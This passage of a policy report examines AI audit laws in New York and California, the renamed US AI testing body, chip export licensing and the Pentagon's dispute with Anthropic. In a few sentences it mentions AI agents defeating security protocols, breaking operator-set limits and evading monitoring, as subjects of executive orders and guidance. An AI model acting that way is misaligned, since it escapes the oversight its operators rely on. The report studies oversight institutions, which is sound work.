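New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check them for bias within the year before use, and must post a summary online. The auditor compares selection rates across groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by posting even a very low one, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

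The city's rules narrowed the law considerably, so that it covers a tool only if the tool's output replaces or overrides human judgement, or counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their hiring tools meet this definition.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to candidates that the law also requires. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, had no tools to audit, or had decided that their tools fell outside the law's definition. An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to post its audit, since the audit could help someone sue it, while fines start at no more than $500.

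The New York State comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years, and 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Most employers never produced an audit and the city rarely checked, which weakened the law even without corrupt auditors.

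### California and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Her law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. According to the law-firm summary on Mondaq, auditors may not take a job if a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity, may not review their own earlier work, and must keep their reports, which go to the audited company, for ten years.

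Legislators loosened AB 1405 before passing it. The digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that the bill originally would have started registration in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for an AI company can therefore try to impress it during the audit and apply once the audit ends.

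SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names the organization Fathom as the bill's sponsor. A state agency will set the criteria and can suspend or remove an IVO. Under the bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California. The bill passed its final Senate vote 37 to 0, a result that is easier to get when a bill requires nothing of AI companies.

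An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", provided the fee does not depend on the result. But in Gujarat, the market rate for audits was below the cost of doing the work. The fee rule also does not address repeat business, so an IVO may still have a reason to favor a company that could hire it again.

An earlier version of the bill might have protected developers of certified models from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A company therefore benefits from having an audit whether or not it passed. Even a lenient audit could have some value in court, though the other side can point out its weaknesses and any bad findings.

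Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited recent cases of AI agents defeating security protocols and hacking companies. The order moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and the registry deadline from January 2029 to December 2027. Newsom also used it to ask for advice on whether large developers should have to host IVOs in their laboratories.

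The resulting report, published in November, recommends going much further. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would have sufficient access to models and would give regulators unredacted findings. None of this is law yet, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. If legislators adopt the recommendations, a voluntary scheme for auditors will have become a compulsory one for developers within months, an example of layering that strengthens the original rule.

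Illinois, unlike California, requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). This removes one weakness of a voluntary scheme, in which the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. But Gujarat's old audits were also annual and compulsory, and requiring annual audits of a few large companies makes each of them a valuable repeat customer for auditors, as the investment banks were for the rating agencies.

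### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield sat on the four-person expert panel behind California's November report. *Regulatory Markets*, her 2023 paper with Clark, proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any whose clients miss the targets.

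Supporters of private regulation have a reasonable case. Private regulators can pay salaries closer to those at AI companies than a public agency can, and they can replace their tests without waiting for a new rule. Competition rewards whoever finds a cheaper way to detect the same danger. The government's job is also easier, at least in principle, because it can judge results without understanding every method.

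The main objection is that verifiers may compete by being lenient. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share from the two largest rating agencies, the incumbents' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that testing stations with more local competitors passed more cars. Stations were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which gave owners good reason to be lenient.

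Hadfield and Clark's answer is licensing, since a regulator that lets its clients miss the targets loses its licence and goes out of business. This could work for frequent harms such as fraud or privacy breaches, where the government soon sees enough cases to compare regulators. Catastrophes are so rare that a lax regulator and a careful one could both have perfect records for years, while the lax one wins more clients. The government would have to inspect the regulators' work directly, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

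*Both eyes open* examines how the government should pay private regulators. In its model, paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies adjust their conduct to how hard regulators look. This discourages regulators from developing better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators regularly and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. Gujarat's accuracy pay worked in roughly this way, but it relied on the repeat readings to show what auditors had missed.

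SB 813 adopts the licensed private verifiers from Hadfield and Clark's proposal, but it doesn't require companies to buy their services or the government to set targets. As the bill stands, competition among IVOs would therefore have few of the controls that the proposal relies on.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

| Regime | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the findings | What a bad result leads to |
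|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Plant and regulator | Penalties, harshest for extreme pollution |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Plant and regulator | The same penalties |
| Credit ratings | Issuer | Issuer | Usually the public | Higher borrowing costs |
| Boeing before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing managers, then the FAA | Redesign or no certificate |
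| New York City | Employer | Employer | Public, in summary | Nothing under this law |
| California, 2026 | Company, if it wants an audit | Company | Company | Possible use in a lawsuit |

The strongest evidence supports having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor, while also checking the auditor's work. An experiment in Gujarat tested this combination directly, and the history of S&P's ratings supports changing who pays. Certification and limits on repeat engagements have much less support as safeguards on their own, since Gujarat had both when 29% of readings were false. They may still be needed, because a regulator that catches a dishonest auditor needs a way to exclude it.

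Repeat checks might be easier for AI than for pollution. A river changes from week to week, but a developer can store a model and let a second team run the same tests on it. Deciding which result is correct is harder. Gujarat had numerical limits for each pollutant and standard ways to measure them, whereas two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore suit narrow questions, such as whether a safeguard blocks a known list of attacks, better than an overall judgement of safety.

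Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. An expert in biological weapons may not be able to test whether a model can evade monitoring, so each auditor would have to be drawn from specialists in the relevant risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A lottery also leaves officials less to decide. If they chose the auditor, a later governor could steer work towards friendly firms or away from critical ones.

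Boeing's experience is a reason to send findings directly to the regulator rather than through the company's managers. It is also a warning about basing IVOs inside laboratories. IVO staff would not be the developer's employees, but they would work beside those employees every day and might hope to join them. This makes the 12-month employment ban that was dropped from AB 1405 more important.

California's panel recommended that the state license auditors, but only that it consider assigning them. The evidence from Gujarat suggests the opposite emphasis.

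## Government testing bodies: the American AI Safety Institute and its successors

Developers pay most private auditors of AI models. Public employees who test models depend instead on politicians for their budget, leaders and instructions, and where testing is voluntary they still need developers to give them access. The American testing body has had three names since 2023, and Congress did not vote on any of the changes.

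### From safety to standards

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after the president signed Executive Order 14110. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specializes in measurement and does not regulate AI. The order had asked NIST for guidelines and benchmarks, but neither it nor any statute created the institute. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute and its British counterpart then published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

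President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute remained in place. Kelly left the next month, and the administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement, seen by one unnamed source, that would rename the institute and keep its duties largely the same. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

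CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and also had to assess foreign AI systems. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that CAISI also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes a statement in which Lutnick's department complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

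This was a fairly mild case of conversion. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reports an advocacy group's view that the core mission had continued under a new name, with support from both parties and from industry.

The next name change had even less to do with testing. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office under the same order. The mission list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

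| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Stated mission | Advance the science of AI safety | Help industry test AI, assess security risks and foreign AI, resist foreign regulation | Same as CAISI |
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision | Executive decision |
| Yearly appropriation | Up to $10 million in 2024 | $10 million in 2026, plus half of a two-year $10 million loan | $10 million |
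| Director | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | Chris Fall, April to July 2026, then NIST's director as acting head | NIST's director as acting head |
| Best-known publications | Joint tests of two American models | Tests of Chinese models | Guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions |
| Formal parent | NIST | NIST | NIST |

The mission text is a poor guide to the work. Since 2025 its stated focus has been "demonstrable risks", which seemed to rule out older worries about AI escaping human control. But in October 2026 CAISSI issued joint guidance on that problem with the NSA, the government's signals intelligence agency, and CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers incidents in which an AI agent, without instruction from anyone, breaks the limits its operator has set. It recommends voluntary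 measures for detecting such an agent, shutting it down and notifying the government.

### The June 2026 order

By spring 2026, the hacking abilities of new models had persuaded some officials that the government should see such models before release. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says Trump had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for review, according to Gizmodo, but the version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30.

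The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the following steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, in consultation with other officials.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
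4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

The order counts the period of up to 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, not from its public release, as press accounts often say. The partners may get a model well before the public does. But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, and a developer can decline to take part. A separate clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

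The order does not mention CAISI, though it requires the other agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, among others. According to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, people familiar with the matter said some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. If those officials are right, this is a clear case of layering. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and unclassified tests, while the NSA gained the power to decide which models matter most.

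The administration finished the testing framework by early August, roughly on schedule, but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results, or even disclose whether a company had taken part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive, but outsiders cannot check what he meant by "productive". There is a good reason to keep hacking tests secret, since a published test can help attackers and lets developers train their models to pass. That reason does not apply to the number of models tested or the days of access each developer allowed.

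### Publication and the White House

In June, The Wall Street Journal also reported that the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. According to Gizmodo's summary, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Later that month, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish the research. In his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Budd praised CAISI's public work on security flaws in Chinese models. The letter shows that Budd took the report seriously, but it is not independent evidence that the White House gave the instruction.

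CAISI's later output does not fit a complete ban. In July it released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in which it judged a Chinese model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and the October guidance followed. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) was therefore too broad when it reported in November that the body had "stopped publishing its research". Officials may now approve publications case by case. Or they may allow assessments of Chinese models and withhold those of American ones, which would keep the work useful for competition with China while sparing American companies embarrassment. The published record does not show which explanation is right, because CAISI's best-known assessments concerned Chinese models even before June.

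The body's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, who had served in the first Trump administration. A department official told the Daily Signal that Commerce had simply chosen someone else. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened, partly because of hostility toward Anthropic. Fall resigned after three months, the department confirmed to Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026).

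It is less certain who supervises the staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, based on unnamed officials, that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the body about six months earlier. Three senior staff would now move to the White House and report to them. Two former officials instead told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts describe supervision shifting toward the White House, but they differ on how formal the shift is, and NIST still presents CAISSI as its own. Trump fired Cairncross in November and temporarily replaced him with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, so even an accurate account of October's arrangement may be out of date.

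### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the renaming order, Trump and leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor to do the same, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called this self-policing. The Accord suggests that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

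None of the four commitments assigns a role to government testers. The administration did not at first explain how it would check compliance. On 3 December it met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to have internal teams and external auditors in place by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

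The officials at that meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. His post, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), names four leaders: Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, and none comes from the Commerce Department. The Force has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

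| Change | Mode | Who pressed for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute becomes CAISI, 2025 | Conversion | New administration | Official announcement |
| Classified testing, June 2026 | Layering | Treasury and White House cyber officials; technology executives reportedly got it narrowed | Published order; press reports on who wanted what |
| Limits on publishing, June 2026 | Conversion, if they last | Cairncross and other White House officials | Press reports, partly contradicted by later publications |
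| CAISI becomes CAISSI, 2026 | None | President | Published order |
| Accord, September 2026 | Layering | White House and AI companies | Signed text |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Layering | President | President's announcement |
| White House supervision, 2026 | Conversion | White House, reportedly at Lutnick's invitation | Unnamed officials |

The table does not show private audits displacing CAISI's tests, but that could happen slowly. If companies can satisfy the White House by hiring their own auditors, they have less reason to spend staff time on CAISI's tests.

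The two coalitions behind the June order were security officials, who wanted earlier access to models, and technology investors, who wanted fewer obligations. A secret, voluntary process run by the NSA gave each some of what it wanted. It hurt those who relied on public findings, including outside researchers and, judging by Budd's letter, some Republican senators. The reported phone calls before the order was scaled back are evidence of industry influence, though Trump's stated reason was that he did not want the government to slow innovation.

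### Britain's institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, in a change that looked much like the American one that followed. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security", created a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. Like CAISI, the British institute has no power to block a model and no statute of its own.

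The British and American institutes have had quite different results. Britain's AI Security Institute still funds research on keeping AI under human control. In December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested, and it gives away its testing software. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, so this comparison measures visible results better than skill.

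Money probably explains part of the gap. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American, but it adds the loan to CAISI's $10 million, so both figures imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

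The British institute is also close to its head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. British ministers have so far chosen to let the institute publish, so contact with political leaders need not stop a testing body from publishing. But a later minister could end that permission without asking Parliament.

### The railroads' commission

In a 1952 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that dependence on goodwill had ruined the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads. Farmers, other shippers and Progressive politicians supported it at first. When their interest faded, the ICC turned to the railroads for support. Railroads praised it, defended its powers and opposed efforts to reorganize it, and in Huntington's view it favoured them over trucks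 and barges in return. He concluded that the ICC no longer deserved its independence.

In 1955, Marver Bernstein generalized this kind of story into a theory that regulatory commissions have a life cycle. He argued that a commission, created after a long campaign, is vigorous in youth, grows cautious in maturity as public attention moves elsewhere, and in old age protects the industry it regulates.

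Later scholars found Bernstein's life cycle theory too simple. Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that railroads had wanted federal regulation from the start, which would mean the ICC never had the vigorous youth the theory describes. Albro Martin argued in 1971 that the ICC had deprived railroads of revenue before the First World War by refusing to let them raise rates, so it can hardly have been serving them then. Kenneth Meier and John Plumlee tested the theory on several federal agencies in 1978 and found little consistent support for it. The ICC's later years also fit the theory poorly. In the late 1970s its commissioners began loosening control of trucking over the objections of the truckers it protected. Congress loosened control further in 1980 and abolished the ICC in 1995.

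The life cycle model fits CAISI poorly. CAISI changed within three years of its creation, while public concern about AI was rising, and new presidents and their appointees drove the changes. Huntington's point about political support holds up better. CAISI has reason to keep companies happy because it calls itself industry's point of contact and depends on companies for early access to unreleased models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Huntington would have found this suspicious, but a company might equally want competent testers who understand its models. A pattern of softer findings for the companies that support CAISI would count against it, but outsiders can't look for one unless the findings are published.

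### Nuclear regulation

American nuclear regulation shows why a testing body's purpose matters. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1972, public hearings revealed that the commission's managers had discouraged its experts from voicing doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress split the agency in 1974, assigning safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another body that later became part of the Energy Department.

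Under CAISI's 2025 mission, the same staff look for dangers in American models and promote American dominance of international standards. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth.

The NRC's critics say the split also had a drawback, because an agency that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity will tend to ask for one more safeguard. No reactor went from first application to operation under the NRC until Vogtle 3 in Georgia did so in 2023. But regulation does not fully explain this. Utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed, and Vogtle 3 started up about seven years late even though the NRC had licensed its construction in 2012.

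In 2024 Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The Senate passed it by 88 votes to 2 and the House by 393 to 13. The NRC's new mission statement, adopted in January 2025, still begins with public health and safety but includes "enabling" nuclear technology. In May 2025, Trump went further by executive order. He told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, review all its rules and reconsider its assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk.

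Both changes moved the agency in the same direction, but they deserve different judgements. The first corrected a plausible bias, and large majorities of both parties passed it after debate. A single president imposed the second, and part of it concerns a scientific question that a deadline does not help answer. No version of the AI testing body's mission has had a bipartisan vote like the one for the first change.

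### The case for moving closer to power

The best defence of CAISI's turn to national security is that the agency might otherwise have disappeared. Trump had revoked the executive order it grew out of, and his officials disliked the word "safety". Concerns about chemical weapons, hacking and competition with China gave those officials their own reasons to keep the testers employed.

Attention from the White House could also make officials more likely to use CAISI's findings, which better tests would not. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's most capable models days before the government restricted them in 2026, and that its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. Presidential advisers and business leaders shaped it instead. Testers who work near those advisers might at least be heard. A White House official told The Information that the move was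 planned because of poor coordination with Commerce. Some people interviewed by the Associated Press thought the move could also bring CAISI more money.

So far, the security argument has not brought CAISI more money. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million. A broader draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million. Under either bill, Congress would still have to approve the spending separately. The 2026 order also gave new testing work to the NSA rather than to CAISI. The security argument may well have saved CAISI but sent the more important tasks elsewhere.

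A statute would protect CAISI from disappearing with a change of president, though its director would still need some protection from dismissal. Congress could also use the statute to specify what CAISI must publish, which no law does now.

### Evidence that testing had weakened

Less publication does not prove that testing has weakened. The NSA may be running harder tests in secret than the old institute ever ran in public. The old institute's record was thin, with only two joint reports on American models before release. There is no good baseline for comparison because nobody published how many models it tested or missed.

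An inspector general or congressional auditor with security clearance could still find out whether government testing has become weaker. They would need to know what share of the most capable American models the government tested before release, for how many days, and whether testers had versions with the usual safeguards removed. They would also need to know how many serious weaknesses the testers found and whether developers fixed them. If access shrank, or testers kept finding problems that developers ignored, testing would have become weaker. It would also be a bad sign if the British institute regularly found serious weaknesses that the Americans had missed in the same models.

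To detect political interference, the auditor could compare testers' drafts with the versions that reached senior officials and check whether findings about companies close to the White House changed more than others. Most of these figures could be published without revealing any classified tests, and the Super Intelligence Force could include them in its February report.

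## Licences and approvals: from controlling risk to bargaining and political pressure

Licensing laws ban an activity until an official approves it, so the official can stop a company without finding any danger. Government testers, by contrast, may be unable to stop a model's release even if they find that the model is dangerous.

### Three uses of the power to refuse

Delay by officials hurts a company that needs a licence, because it must wait for approval before it can act. Under an ordinary safety rule, the company may carry on until the government shows that it broke the rule, however long that takes.

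An official can therefore use a licence to screen for risk by demanding evidence before anyone is exposed to harm, to protect existing licence holders by excluding newcomers, as in Stigler's model, or to extract a concession. A company that values an approval at $100 million would rationally give up anything worth less than that to get it, whether money, changed behaviour or silence on a political question.

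Concessions can undermine screening. Let B be the public benefit of an activity and H the expected harm. An official who only screens for risk approves when:

B > H

If the government also receives a payment, T, an official who counts the money approves when:

B + T > H

The first official refuses approval when the benefit is 40 and the harm is 50. The second official approves in return for a payment of 25, although the expected harm is still 50. A condition such as regular inspections might instead cut the harm to 30, which would justify approval without any payment. A payment could in theory compensate the public for a risk, as a pollution tax does, but the official who wants the revenue should not estimate the harm.

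### Chip exports to China

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, with applications to be denied by default. It wanted to slow the Chinese military's use of AI, and had support from security officials and from critics of China in both parties. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, opposed the controls and developed weaker chips that the controls did not cover. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the last of these, the H20.

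That August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and the company then agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The chip was no less useful to the Chinese military than it had been in April. The new coalition consisted of a president who wanted revenue, a company that wanted its market back, and advisers such as David Sacks, who argued that Chinese developers should depend on American hardware. The deal was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 statute forbids fees for export licence applications. It also brought in little money, because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20.

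In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, after what Lau and colleagues describe as months of lobbying by Huang. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, only approved customers could buy the chips, which would travel from Taiwan through the United States, where officials would inspect them and collect a 25% duty. This route turns an export charge into an import duty, which is presumably easier to defend in court.

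The administration argued on security grounds that a total ban had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that selling them older American chips would slow this down. Beijing's reaction gives the argument some support. It considered requiring H200 buyers to invest in domestic chips too, which suggests that it also expected imports to hurt Chinese chipmakers.

A January 2026 rule then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Export licensing records are normally confidential, so outsiders could not see how the Commerce Department used this discretion until Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the records on 19 November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and Commerce had approved 879,868, according to Mathur in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for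 massive AI chip exports to China*.

None of these chips had shipped as of May. Beijing also had to allow the sales, and did so only in the quarter ending in July. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China in the following quarter and then halted shipments. The US government's share of those sales would be about $600 million.

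Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. He noted that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That is true of the list as it stood in November, but Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on it when Commerce approved their orders. Tencent was already listed, and its 150,000 chips make up 17% of the total. The records also show that Commerce approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, including 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 that Alibaba wanted. But companies may have asked for more than they expected to get, and Tencent received everything it asked for.

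In November, Commerce tightened the rules for Chinese companies that have advanced chips made abroad or rent them in foreign data centres. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, has since cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

In Congress, Republican critics of China and Democrats who want to investigate the administration are together pushing for tighter limits. Their push gained momentum after reports that Huang had had a relationship with someone US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, a suspicion Huang disputes. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

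A statutory ban would leave officials with no approvals to trade for money. It would also make it harder to permit sales that become harmless as chips age, as happened with the computer export limits of the 1990s.

The evidence of bargaining is stronger than the evidence of capture. Nvidia's lobbying preceded both relaxations, but Trump had his own reasons for them, and whether selling older chips harms American security is disputed. The revenue share, however, has no obvious security purpose.

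### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also use its power as a customer to bargain. Two American statutes let the defense secretary exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk" and stop contractors from using its products in certain military work. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry left military computers open to attack. It passed a broader one in 2018. Lawfare, a site on national security law, found only one publicly reported use of either statute before 2026.

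Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

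According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. When the deadline came, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both statutes. The next morning, the Pentagon's negotiator sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

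The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders must be able to rely on a system to do everything the contract allows, and Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or refuse to work with it, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

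Anthropic argued that openly negotiating contract terms is nothing like sabotage. The Pentagon could also have bought from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. In California, no one rebutted its evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deploys it. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists filings in support of the company from several technology trade associations and from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity.

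| | 2010 statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 statute (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
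| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Present position | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond first, and had stretched a law aimed at covert attacks. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wider order to contractors.

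The D.C. Circuit's majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it under the 2018 law, even if the developer means well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the other statute. But the courts differed over the Pentagon's motive, with the majority finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

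The surviving designation bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

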